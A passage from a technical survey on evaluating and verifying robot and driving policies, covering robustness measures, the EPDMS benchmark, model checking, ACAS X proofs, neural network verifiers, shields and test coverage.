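The standard score depends only on the worst moment, so a robot that dips to 2.4 metres once scores the same as one that stays at 2.4 metres all day. It can also miss a dip between two readings. When a rule joins a distance and a speed with "and", the score compares metres with metres per second, a comparison that means little unless someone has scaled them sensibly.

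The score also doesn't measure how close a system comes to missing a deadline. Suppose a robot must slow to below 0.1 m/s within one second. A robot that stops after 0.2 seconds and one that stops after 0.98 seconds both score 0.1, because a speed of zero is 0.1 m/s below the limit, but a short delay would make only the slower one fail. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) uses a separate measure, time robustness, for how much shift in timing a system can tolerate.

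### Four kinds of robustness

Robustness figures are hard to interpret unless they come with a statement of what varied. Let $J$ be any measure where higher is better, $u_0$ the normal conditions and $U$ the range of conditions the testers allow. The loss is then

$$\Delta(\pi) = J(\pi, u_0) - \min_{u \in U} J(\pi, u).$$

Different choices of $U$ test different things, and a policy can do well on one and badly on another.

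**Errors in the sensed state.** The world stays the same but the policy receives a wrong description of it. Subtracting 0.5 metres from the logged distances, as above, is only a first check, because a policy that sees the wrong distance may choose a different action. Testers therefore have to put the error into the input and run the policy again.

Under **changed dynamics**, the description is right, but an action has a different effect. A robot moving at 1 m/s stops in half a metre if its brakes deliver 1 m/s². On a wet floor that halves the braking, it needs a metre, so a policy that starts braking 0.7 metres from an obstacle is no longer safe.

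An experiment by Cao and colleagues shows how much the choice of variation can matter. They tested a planner trained on real camera images on computer-rendered versions of the same scenes. Its internal map of the scene became less accurate, as overlap with the truth fell from 46.0 to 37.6, but its driving score fell only slightly, from 62.3 to 61.0. They then started the car from displaced positions, like those it might reach if it strayed from the expert's path. The map was about as accurate as before (36.9), but the driving score fell to 44.2. Some of that drop may come from the scenes themselves, since the displaced ones are set four seconds later.

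**Other agents' behaviour.** A policy may rely on other people doing what they did in the recording. Wang and colleagues point out that a lane change just in front of another car can look safe if that car replays its recorded path. In a reactive simulator, the other driver may brake or swerve. A very timid planner also looks good in a replay, but it gets stuck when it has to find a gap in live traffic. The current version of NAVSIM partly addresses this by using a simple rule-based model to make cars respond to the planner, but pedestrians still follow the recording.

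**Variation from run to run.** The same policy can get different results under the same stated conditions because of chance in the surroundings, the simulator or its own sampling. Wang and colleagues put this variation at about 5 points on their simulator's 100-point driving score. Two of the planners they list scored 89.2 and 87.1, and such scores typically come from single runs, so the planners' order could easily be due to chance. Confidence intervals express this uncertainty, and tests of language-model agents also use pass^k, which measures success on all $k$ attempts.

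### The average, the worst case and the tail

Results that vary have to become a number somehow, and the choice can reverse a ranking. The average treats a large loss in a few runs as equal to a small loss in many. The worst case ignores how likely anything is. Between them is the mean of the worst few per cent, also called conditional value at risk:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} q_u\,du,$$

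where $q_u$ is the return that separates the worst fraction $u$ of runs from the rest. With 1,000 test runs and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is simply the mean of the worst 50.

The corridor robot shows the difference:

| Policy | Average return | Mean of worst 5% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until clear | 6.4 | 0.5 | −10 |
| Squeeze past, collision at −50 | 4 | −50 | −50 |
| Squeeze past, collision at −20 | 7 | −20 | −20 |

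The bottom row uses the badly chosen reward. Under this reward, squeezing past has a better average than waiting but a far worse tail mean, because one squeeze in ten ends in a collision and the worst 5% of runs are therefore all collisions. A tail measure can thus help catch some mistakes in the reward that are not visible in the average.

The mean of the worst 50 runs can still miss rare collisions. If only one squeeze in 1,000 hit someone, those 50 runs would contain one collision and 49 clean deliveries, and their mean would be 9.4. The worst case would still be −20, but worst cases depend on what the testers include in the simulation and can be uninformative. The −10 for waiting, for example, is the limit for a person who never moves. For rare, serious harm, it is usually better to report the collision rate separately than to rely on a summary of returns.

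### Inside a composite driving score

Benchmarks tend to combine several measures so that planners can have a ranking. NAVSIM's current version gives a planner camera images, its recent motion and a command such as "left", and scores the four-second path it returns. Cao and colleagues call the result the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS):

$$\text{EPDMS} = \text{NC}\cdot\text{DAC}\cdot\text{DDC}\cdot\text{TLC}\cdot\frac{5\,(\text{EP} + \text{TTC}) + 2\,(\text{LK} + \text{HC} + \text{EC})}{16}.$$

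The four factors in front of the fraction check that the car causes no at-fault collision (NC), stays on the drivable area (DAC), drives in the right direction (DDC) and obeys traffic lights (TLC). If any of them is zero, the whole score is zero. NC and DDC can also be one half. NC is one half, for instance, when the car hits a single static object such as a traffic cone. The fraction averages progress along the route (EP), the time-to-collision check, lane keeping (LK), smoothness relative to the car's earlier motion (HC) and consistency between successive plans (EC). Progress can take any value from 0 to 1, and the other four are 0 or 1.

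This formula is still in use. *DriveWLA* (October 2026) uses the same gates and weights. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (November 2026) reports the resulting score alongside the older NAVSIM score, which has only NC and DAC as gates and averages progress (weight 5), time to collision (weight 5) and one comfort term (weight 2).

The gates can't be traded against anything, but the averaged terms can, and time to collision is one of the averaged terms. Suppose two planners pass every gate. Planner A makes full progress, keeps its lane and drives smoothly, but at one point it comes within 0.9 seconds of a collision. Planner B keeps its distance and its lane, makes 60% of the possible progress and fails both comfort checks. Their scores are

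$$A = \frac{5 + 0 + 2 + 2 + 2}{16} \approx 0.69, \qquad B = \frac{3 + 5 + 2 + 0 + 0}{16} \approx 0.63.$$

The newer score ranks the planner that nearly crashed above B, whereas the older formula would have ranked B higher, by 0.67 to 0.58. The newer score has more gates, but its extra comfort and lane terms cut the weight of time to collision in the average from 42% to 31%.

Progress can also outweigh failed collision checks on the public leaderboard, where the final score multiplies the result on real scenes by a weighted average over displaced ones. In a March 2026 snapshot that Cao and colleagues print, a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed came first with 56.6, ahead of SimScale with 53.2. PDM-Closed failed the time-to-collision check in 6.5% of the real scenes, and SimScale failed it in 0.5%. PDM-Closed more than made up the difference by scoring 100 for progress, against 69.6 for SimScale.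 Part of that lead comes from the benchmark's design, which measures progress against the best of PDM-Closed's own candidate paths, as Dauner and colleagues explain.

Wang and colleagues would emphasize progress even more. Across eight planners, progress in NAVSIM's older score predicted the simulator's driving score better than the collision gate did, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for progress and 0.45 for the gate. But the driving score is also a composite, and each spell of driving too slowly multiplies it by 0.7, the same penalty as running a red light. Predicting it well is therefore different from predicting safety. Cao and colleagues do not claim that their own score predicts results on real roads.

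EPDMS also has a filter that automatically passes the planner on any check that the human driver in the recording failed. This is meant to excuse labelling errors and sensible exceptions, such as crossing into the opposite lane to get round an obstacle. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that the filter can badly distort scores. Under one combination of software versions, a numerical fault sent the simulated cars kilometres off the road. A replay of the human's own driving therefore failed nearly everywhere, and the filter excused a blind planner, which drove straight ahead with no information about other road users, on the same checks. The blind planner scored 79.6 and the human replay 74.0. When Wei and colleagues bypassed the faulty calculation, the blind planner scored 13.3 and the human replay 88.9.

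The filter also had a bug that the developers fixed in September 2025, according to the change log in GitPedia's *Navsim*. *DriveFuture* (2026) marks scores from before the fix with an asterisk because the fix changed the measure.

The filter has also affected training. *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the labels for a planner that learns to rate 16,384 candidate paths per scene. Wherever the human had failed a check, the labelling program marked every candidate as passing it. This erased a distinction between good and bad candidates in 10.9% of 103,288 scenes, mostly for lane keeping. When Guo and colleagues briefly continued training with the original labels restored, lane keeping improved by 2.5 to 3.5 points on the affected test scenes, but successive plans became less consistent. They had to switch the filter off to measure this,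 and even then the overall EPDMS did not distinguish the two versions.

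## Mathematical proof about decision rules and neural policies

The measures in section 3 describe only the inputs and runs that somebody chose to try, whereas a mathematical proof covers every case in a stated set, including those nobody thought of. A robot that never breaks a rule in 10,000 test runs may still break it in the next one. A proof that the robot never breaks the rule excludes that possibility, as long as the mathematics describes the robot correctly. Proofs are easiest for components with explicit logic, harder for neural networks, and harder still for a network whose choices affect its later inputs.

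### Trying every combination of beliefs

A model checker is a program that explores every state a system can reach and compares each one with a requirement. When it finds a violation, it returns the steps that led there, which engineers call a counterexample. Suppose the parcel robot has three rules and acts on the first that applies:

1. If the robot has stood still for 30 seconds, reverse to the passing place.
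2. If an object is ahead, stop.
3. Otherwise, drive on.

The requirement is that the robot never moves towards an object in its belief state. Three yes-or-no facts matter: whether an object is ahead, whether one is behind, and whether the 30 seconds are up. The checker tries all eight combinations and finds two violations, both when the time is up and an object is behind the robot. After "and nothing is behind it" is added to the first rule, a second run finds no violations, which proves the requirement for all eight combinations. Twenty such facts would give about a million combinations, which is still little work for a computer.

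Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues developed this kind of check for rational agents, which are programs with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Their checker runs the agent's own program, not a simplified copy. Whenever information might arrive from the sensors, the checker explores both the case where it arrives and the case where it doesn't. One of their agents flies an unmanned aircraft, and they checked it against three rules of the air. For example, whenever the agent believes something is approaching head-on, it must also believe the aircraft is heading to the right.

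That requirement is about the system's beliefs, so the proof doesn't show that those beliefs are true. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues also proved that a search-and-rescue robot leaves an area only if it believes that it has found a person or that the area is empty. Its sensors might miss a person under rubble, and the robot would then leave without violating the proven requirement. If engineers assume that the sensors detect everyone, they can prove that the robot leaves only when it has found someone or the area really is empty, but that assumption needs its own evidence. This kind of proof can rule out the collision in row 1 of the table in section 2, where the robot knows about the object, but not the one in row 5, where it doesn't.

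Failed proofs can also reveal errors. An attempt to prove that a satellite would always return to its path showed that a message could arrive during a repair and leave the agent trying to move to two places at once. Testing would have found this error only if the tester had sent the message at exactly the wrong moment.

The method works because such an agent bases its decisions on a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether a distance has fallen below a threshold. Fisher (2021), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, therefore recommends using neural networks to recognise patterns and leaving the decisions to an explicit agent. Designers who want a trained policy to make the decisions can't follow that advice.

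### A safety controller for a shared work cell

Yes-or-no facts also leave no room for a sensor that fails one time in twenty. Probabilistic model checkers handle chance by working on an MDP. Let $p(s)$ be the highest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching an accident from state $s$. It is 1 in an accident state, and in every other state

$$p(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, p(s').$$

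The checker starts with $p$ at zero outside the accident states and applies the equation repeatedly until the values converge. In the corridor example from section 1, the accident probability is 0.1 if the robot squeezes past and 0 if it waits until the corridor clears. If it waits one step and then squeezes past if the person is still there, the probability is $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$. The maximum is therefore 0.1. Replacing the maximum in the equation with a minimum gives the safest policy instead.

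In *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020) used PRISM, a checker of this type, to design a safety controller for a work cell at a British company. An operator, a robot arm and a spot welder share the cell. The company's existing sensors trigger an emergency stop when someone comes too close. The new controller can also take gentler steps, such as slowing the arm or limiting its force, and can restart the work once the operator has left.

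In their model, there is a 10% chance that the operator enters while the arm and welder are running, a 5% chance that the range finder misses this, and a 20% chance that a missed entry ends in an accident. The probability of an accident from missed detections alone is therefore $0.1 \times 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.001$, or one accident per thousand opportunities. PRISM searches the model's possible policies for one that does best on chosen aims, such as high productivity, and then checks the result against requirements.

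Gleirscher and Calinescu built seven models, each with one more critical event than the last. The smallest has 322 states. The largest has 21,670 states and about 102,000 transitions, and PRISM found a policy for it in under a minute. *Verification of deciding requirements*, their guidance for engineers, describes the models as having up to seven concurrent hazards, although three of the seven events are accidents, such as sparks injuring the operator.

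The results depended heavily on the aim for which a policy was chosen. In the largest model, a policy chosen for effective use of the controller returned the cell to safety without an accident from every hazardous state it could reach. A policy chosen for productivity did so with an average probability of 72%, and an accident was certain from at least one hazardous state.

The 100% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. It counts only hazards the controller has already sensed, so it leaves out missed detections. The policy also sets the operator's moves as well as the controller's, so part of the success may come from the operator cooperating. Gleirscher and Calinescu acknowledge that a high score does not by itself show that the controller is effective. They had no industrial data and used best guesses for the probabilities.

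Their guidance also lists three assumptions: the tracking system reliably reports who is where, the trained operator behaves within reasonable limits, and the machines carry out commands accurately, for instance by reacting to a stop signal within milliseconds. AMLAS-RL, a method for assuring trained policies, includes a model-checking step too.

### Proofs about aircraft in continuous motion

Aircraft positions and speeds vary continuously, so a checker cannot list the states one by one. Proofs about hybrid systems, which combine separate decisions with continuous motion, treat the positions and speeds as symbols. The best-known case is ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed for airliners. It gives the pilot vertical advisories, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute" or "do not descend". The designers modelled encounters between aircraft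 as an MDP and computed a large table of scores, which the system uses to choose an advisory in flight.

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the development team to check this table. They define a collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They first worked out each advisory's safe region, which is all the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory avoids a collision.

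In a simplified case, two aircraft fly level at the same height, directly towards each other, and one pilot is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The model assumes an upward acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. At that minimum, the aircraft needs about 5.55 seconds to gain 100 feet. It gains 39 feet in the 3.1 seconds it takes to reach the required climb rate, and the other 61 feet in the next 2.4 seconds. If the aircraft close at 800 feet per second, the advisory is safe only when they start more than about $500 + 800 \times 5.55 \approx 4{,}900$ feet apart. A pilot who flies level for three seconds before reacting needs about 7,300 feet.

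Jeannin and colleagues then proved that advisories inside the safe regions prevent collisions. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which reuses their theorem, gives it in this form:

$$(\mathit{init} \land L) \rightarrow [\,((\mathit{advisory};\,?L \;\cup\; \mathit{skip});\ \mathit{acc};\ \mathit{motion})^*\,]\ \mathit{nocol}.$$

$L$ is the condition that the current advisory is safe, and $\mathit{init}$ contains simple facts, such as that certain constants are not negative. The square brackets mean "after every possible run of". In each round, the system either issues a new advisory that passes the test $?L$ or keeps the old one ($\mathit{skip}$). The pilot then accelerates and the aircraft move. The star means that there can be any number of rounds. The conclusion, $\mathit{nocol}$, is that no collision occurs.

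The theorem doesn't refer to the score table, so as a last step Jeannin and colleagues checked the table against it at all 648,591,384,375 grid points. Assuming a three-second reaction time, they found that at 97.7% of the points, either the table's advisory was provably safe or no advisory was. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the table's advisory was not provably safe although another one was.

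In one counterexample, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. Another aircraft, 1,200 feet higher and 4,000 feet away, is descending at the same rate. Without an advisory, they would pass through the same height after 12 seconds, while still more than 1,800 feet apart. The table's advisory is "do not climb", and following it levels off the first aircraft and puts it on a collision course. The team traced the error mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing, and the developers began improving that part of the system.

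Many of the 15 billion points may be false alarms. The model assumes that the pilot follows an advisory forever, so it rejects advisories that ACAS X would have corrected a few seconds later. The comparison also covers only the grid points. The system interpolates between them, and can select an advisory there that isn't the best at any neighbouring grid point.

The proof also assumes that sensors are perfect, that neither aircraft turns and that the other one flies in a straight line. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) removed the last assumption by treating the encounter as a game. In their models the other pilot can manoeuvre independently, even in ways that make a collision more likely. They proved that, under stated conditions, the first pilot always has a way to avoid a collision. They still had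 to limit how sharply the other aircraft can manoeuvre, because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft.

### Bounding the output of a neural network

A neural policy has no list of rules to check one by one, and its inputs usually vary continuously, so verifiers calculate bounds on the network's output over a whole range of inputs at once. Many of the networks they handle are built from ReLU units, which compute $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, leaving positive numbers unchanged and turning negative ones into zero.

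Suppose a tiny network receives a sensor reading $x$ between 0 and 1 and calculates how much better slowing down scores than continuing:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - 0.5) + 0.1.$$

The robot slows down whenever $y$ is positive, and the engineers want to prove that it slows down for every reading. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks the lowest and highest value of each part. The first ReLU lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so $y$ is at least $0 - 0.5 + 0.1 = -0.4$. This lower bound is negative, so it does not settle whether $y$ is always positive. The bound is loose because it combines the smallest value of the first ReLU, at $x = 0$, with the largest value of the second, at $x = 1$, and no single reading produces both.

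Splitting the range at $x = 0.5$ solves the problem. In the lower half the second ReLU is zero, so $y = x + 0.1$, which is at least 0.1. In the upper half both inputs are non-negative, so $y = x - (x - 0.5) + 0.1 = 0.6$. This proves that $y$ is at least 0.1 over the whole range, so the robot always slows down.

Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. Instead of a fixed upper limit of 0.5 for the second ReLU, a verifier can use a straight line that lies on or above it throughout the range, in this case $0.5x$. Then

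$$y \ge x - 0.5x + 0.1 = 0.5x + 0.1 \ge 0.1,$$

which is the same proof without any splitting. Leading verifiers pass linear bounds of this kind through the network layer by layer and split only where the result is still too loose.

Splitting a ReLU unit whose input could be positive or negative doubles the number of cases, so 300 undecided units could in principle require $2^{300}$ cases, a 91-digit number. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes this growth as the main limit on earlier methods and explains how an algorithm called Reluplex delays splitting. Reluplex first solves the linear parts of the problem, allowing ReLU units to have outputs that don't match their inputs. It then repairs the mismatches and splits a unit into two cases only when necessary. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends the algorithm to convolutional networks,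 the type common in image processing, many problems need no splitting.

### Correct answers and a collision

Reluplex became known through ACAS Xu, a version of the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which advises turns instead of climbs. Its table was so large that researchers compressed an early prototype into 45 small neural networks. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. Its five inputs describe the two aircraft, and each of its five outputs corresponds to one advisory. The system issues the advisory with the lowest output.

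*Reluplex* (2017) tested the algorithm on these networks, which were about ten times larger than those earlier methods could handle. The properties it checked concern single outputs. One requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest output when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Verification originally took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. The same properties have since become a standard exercise. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report a time limit of 116 seconds for each of the 186 checks.

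None of these properties requires that the aircraft avoid each other, and five years after the Reluplex results, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) showed that the networks can let them collide. The paper examined whole encounters, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's course and hence the next set of inputs. Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions to find which earlier states could lead to them. They divided the possible states into small cells and refined the cells until they either had a proof of safety or found a collision that also occurred with the original networks. Collisions occurred even though Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and another aircraft that only flies straight. In part of one encounter, the networks advise a weak right turn for nine seconds and then a strong one,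 while the distance between the aircraft shrinks from about 4,200 feet to 1,800.

The two results are compatible because the earlier proofs cover only selected regions of the input space and one decision at a time. They miss gradual failures like that of the wall-scraping robot in section 1. The 45 networks were a research prototype, so the later result doesn't show that any aircraft in service is unsafe.

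### Following a policy through time

Bak and Tran's method is a form of closed-loop reachability analysis, which calculates every state that a system could reach under its policy. More often, the calculation runs forwards from a set of initial states. It bounds the actions that the policy could choose in those states, uses the states and actions to bound the next states, and repeats. If none of the sets of states contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the number of steps calculated.

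The sets tend to grow, which makes safety harder to prove. Suppose a robot is between 4 and 4.2 metres from a wall, and at each step its policy moves it forward by half of its distance beyond one metre, or $0.5\,(d-1)$. The robot approaches the one-metre mark but never crosses it, and after five steps its true distance is between 1.09 and 1.10 metres. A verifier that bounds the distance and the movement separately calculates a wider range. In the first step it combines the shortest distance, 4, with the longest movement, 1.6, even though the robot makes that movement only from 4.2 metres. The range widens by half at each step, and after five steps it runs from 0.34 to 1.86 metres, so the verifier can't prove that the robot stays at least half a metre from the wall.

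Modern tools reduce this growth by recording how each action depends on the state, or by splitting the initial set into smaller pieces. A separate competition covers such closed-loop problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition, in which four tools were applied to 12 benchmarks.

### Certificates for unlimited time

A barrier certificate proves that a system stays safe at every future step, whereas checking a fixed number of steps leaves later ones unproven. The certificate is a function of the state, $B$, that meets three conditions: $B \le 0$ in every starting state, $B > 0$ in every unsafe state, and if $B \le 0$ now, then $B \le 0$ after the next step. $B$ therefore stays at or below zero throughout every run, so no run reaches an unsafe state.

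For a robot that can brake at 1 m/s², a suitable function is

$$B = \frac{v^2}{2} - d,$$

the distance it needs to stop minus the distance it has. The robot can still stop in time as long as $B$ is not positive. To use $B$ as a certificate, engineers must prove that the policy always brakes early enough to keep it that way.

When chance is involved, the corresponding tool is a supermartingale certificate. This is a function $V$ that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and on average does not increase from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the starting value of $V$. The same reasoning applies to a gambler who enters a fair game with one penny. The gambler's average wealth stays at one penny, so the chance of ever holding a hundred pennies is at most 1%.

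For example, a robot drives along a wall, and at each step it drifts one centimetre away from the wall with probability 2/3 or one centimetre towards it with probability 1/3. At $k$ centimetres from the wall, let $V = (1/2)^k$, which equals 1 on contact. Its average after the next step is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k+1} + \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k-1} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k},$$

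so it does not increase. A robot that starts ten centimetres away has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of ever touching the wall, however long it drives.

Such functions are hard to find by hand for a neural policy, so researchers train a second network to act as the certificate and use a verifier to check its conditions. In cersyve, a benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe, the verifier receives a single network that combines the certificate, the policy and the equations of motion. It must check the conditions for every state within set limits, and the certificate is invalid if the conditions fail at any of those states.

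### Shields

A shield is a small, verified rule between the policy and the motors that passes on safe actions and replaces unsafe ones, so nothing has to be proved about the policy itself. For example, the robot in section 3 needs half a metre to stop from 1 m/s. If it decides ten times a second, it covers another 0.1 metres before its next decision. The shield therefore allows "continue" only if the path is clear for at least 0.6 metres, and otherwise brakes.

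Because the proof concerns the shield and the robot's motion, it holds for a network of any size and remains valid after retraining, even though a single update can change many of the network's choices. Jeannin and colleagues proposed a shield for ACAS X that would compare each advisory with the safe regions and replace it if necessary. They noted that this would add another decision-making component to the system. They also discussed with the developers the alternative of penalising unsafe advisories, either when calculating the table or when adjusting its scores in flight.

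Shields need a safe action to fall back on. When two aircraft are already too close, no advisory works, so the shield has to step in while one still can. The insulin pump in section 2 has no safe default, so its shield would have to encode almost as much medical knowledge as the policy. A shield also acts on the belief state, so it can't brake for an object the sensors missed. If it steps in too early, it may stop a robot from ever getting through a busy corridor.

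Fisher criticises a related habit as "far too popular", in which engineers let a system act freely and rely on a monitor to flag bad behaviour. The criticism applies most strongly to monitors that only raise an alarm. A verified shield can also overrule the policy, but it is not evidence that the policy makes good decisions. If the shield overrules the policy every few seconds, the robot may be safe but unable to do its job.

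### How large a network can verifiers handle?

Seven tools were ranked in VNN-COMP 2025, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting. In the main part of the competition it settled 2,575 problems, 1,493 by showing that the property held and 1,082 by finding a counterexample. A selection of the benchmarks shows the range of sizes that the tools attempted, though not always with success:

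| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 |
| cersyve | Safety certificates for nine control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |
| ACAS Xu | Turn advisories for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 |
| LinearizeNN | Steering a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Image classification | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGGNet16 | Image classification | 138 million | up to 150,528 |

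The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. For the image classifiers, the verifier typically checks whether small changes to the pixels of one picture could change its label. A proof for a decision-making component often has to cover a much larger region, and a certificate has to cover the entire state space. The benchmarks that require this have at most a few thousand parameters and six state variables.

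Language models that choose actions far exceed these sizes. In the competition's language benchmark, safeNLP, a language model turns sentences into numbers, but the tools verify only the classifier that receives those numbers, which has about 4,000 parameters. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the next edition for July 2026, so the 2025 sizes may already be out of date.

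Verifiers can have bugs too. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. It also includes problems with known answers to catch faulty tools. One entrant, SobolBox, samples many inputs and, if it finds no violation, reports that the property holds. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound, so not every "holds" in the competition results is a proof.

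Rounding errors caused another difficulty in 2025, when Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke the rule on one computer but not on another because the hardware rounded numbers differently. Two tools swapped places in the ranking when the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth. Safety engineers therefore have good reason to demand a margin above zero and to run the checks on the hardware that the robot will use.

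Some verifiers now output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check, but these proofs can be very long. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a method that shortens them by 37% to 82% and cuts checking time by 30% to 88%, while adding 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. Checking the proof independently protects against bugs in the verifier, but not against a badly chosen property.

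### When the model of the world is wrong

The usual objection to this work is that a proof is only as good as its model of the world. Fisher argues that every probabilistic model of a real environment is wrong, often very wrong, and that nobody knows by how much. Fisher adds that small errors in the model can have huge effects with learned policies, so the evidence from such models is weak.

In the example of the robot by the wall, a small error in an assumption greatly changes the result. If the probability of drifting away is 0.6 instead of 2/3, the chance of ever touching the wall from ten centimetres rises from 1 in 1,024 to $(2/3)^{10}$, or about 1.7%. The proof is still correct, but a difference of less than seven percentage points makes a collision about eighteen times more likely.

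A model's assumptions can also be harder to notice than a stated probability. In the drone benchmark in the table, the equations of motion are a small neural network trained to imitate a drone. In the taxiing benchmark, another network generates the runway images from four numbers, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for variation in the surroundings. A proof about that system covers only the images the network can generate, which may not include, for example, a wet runway at dusk.

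Engineers can instead replace exact assumptions with worst-case limits, as Cleaveland and colleagues did when they let the other aircraft manoeuvre. A limit is easier to defend than a probability because engineers need only show that real conditions stay within it. But wider limits make proof possible in fewer situations, and the limits can also be wrong. For example, if a wet floor halves the robot's braking, the shield described above starts to brake half a metre too late and the robot hits the object at about 0.7 m/s.

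Another reply is that a proof forces engineers to write down their assumptions so that others can test them. This is convincing for some assumptions but less so for others. In the work cell, an engineer can measure how quickly the arm reacts to a stop signal, but it is much harder to establish that a trained operator will always behave "within reasonable limits", particularly at the end of a long shift.

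Dennis, Fisher and colleagues prove facts about a system's choices instead of their outcomes, which avoids most of the modelling. The objection then has little force, but the conclusion is narrower, because someone else has to show that the system's beliefs are accurate. Fisher recommends combining proof with simulation and practical tests, so that each can expose errors in the others.

A correct model doesn't guarantee a correct program. Gleirscher and Peleska (2021), in *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems*, point out that a verified controller passes through several tools and levels of abstraction before it becomes running code. They propose generating the code from the verified controller and then testing it completely against its intended behaviour.

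The objection applies much less to counterexamples. A proof fails if the model leaves out something important, but engineers can replay a counterexample on the real software to check whether it is genuine. Bak and Tran confirmed their collisions on the original networks, and the ACAS X team used its counterexamples to improve the design and create new simulation tests. Both models were simplified but accurate enough for the engineers to know where to look.

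## Test design and automated search for wrong decisions

Many policies are too large for the proofs in section 4, or operate in environments that nobody can model accurately enough. Engineers then have to run the policy, usually in a simulator, and look for wrong decisions. They can choose the test situations by hand or use a program to search for ones in which the policy fails. Either way, they have to decide when they have tested enough and whether a wrong decision by the policy caused a bad result.

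### Coverage of written rules and of networks

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is aviation's established measure of how thoroughly a set of tests exercises written decision logic. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, requires it for the most safety-critical programs. A condition is a single yes-or-no fact, and a decision combines conditions into one yes-or-no result. The tests must make every condition and every decision come out both true and false, and must show that each condition can change the decision's result on its own.

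Suppose a robot sounds its horn when "A and (B or C)" is true, where A means that the robot is moving, B that a person is ahead, and C that a blind corner is near. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Test | A: moving | B: person ahead | C: corner near | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Horn |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Silent |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Silent |
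| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Horn |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the result changes. The same is true of B in tests 1 and 3, and of C in tests 3 and 4. A decision with 20 conditions can need as few as 21 tests, instead of the roughly one million needed to cover every combination.

These tests catch many programming errors. For example, if the programmer had written "A and B and C", the horn would stay silent in test 1. But the tests miss the faulty rule "(A and B) or C", which makes a parked robot sound its horn near a corner. That rule gives the correct result in all four tests, and the tests even satisfy MC/DC for it. Replacing test 2 with a parked robot near a corner and no person ahead would also satisfy the criterion and would expose the error.

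MC/DC is still useful because a reviewer can trace a coverage gap to its cause. Under DO-178C, engineers write tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code those tests exercised. An unexercised condition points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that serves no purpose.

A neural policy's program multiplies and adds in the same way for every input and has no conditions of this kind, so a single test can execute nearly every line. Researchers therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds some threshold in at least one test. A team could reach 100% and learn little, because no requirement states what the robot should do when a particular neuron is active. In 2020 Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues found that generating tests for higher neuron coverage led to fewer detected defects.

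Neuron coverage also concerns single inputs. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) point out in *MDPFuzz* that a policy responds to a sequence of states of any length, while the number of neurons is fixed. The measure also requires access to the network's internals, which a buyer of a commercial system may not have.

State coverage divides the possible situations into regions and counts how many the tests reach. The number of regions quickly becomes unmanageable. One driving test described below varies 63 quantities, and two values for each would give about nine quintillion combinations. Larger regions are easier to cover but mix safe situations with dangerous ones. A robot that brakes at 1 m/s² can stop within a metre from 0.5 m/s but not from 2 m/s, so a region defined only by "one metre from a person" contains both safe and dangerous situations.

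### Was the failure avoidable?

Suppose a test places a child 20 centimetres in front of a robot moving at 1 m/s. The robot needs half a metre to stop, so it will hit the child whatever it does. An oracle that checks only for collisions records a failure, but that failure is not evidence against the policy. This is one form of the oracle problem, the difficulty of judging a test result when nobody can specify the correct result in advance.

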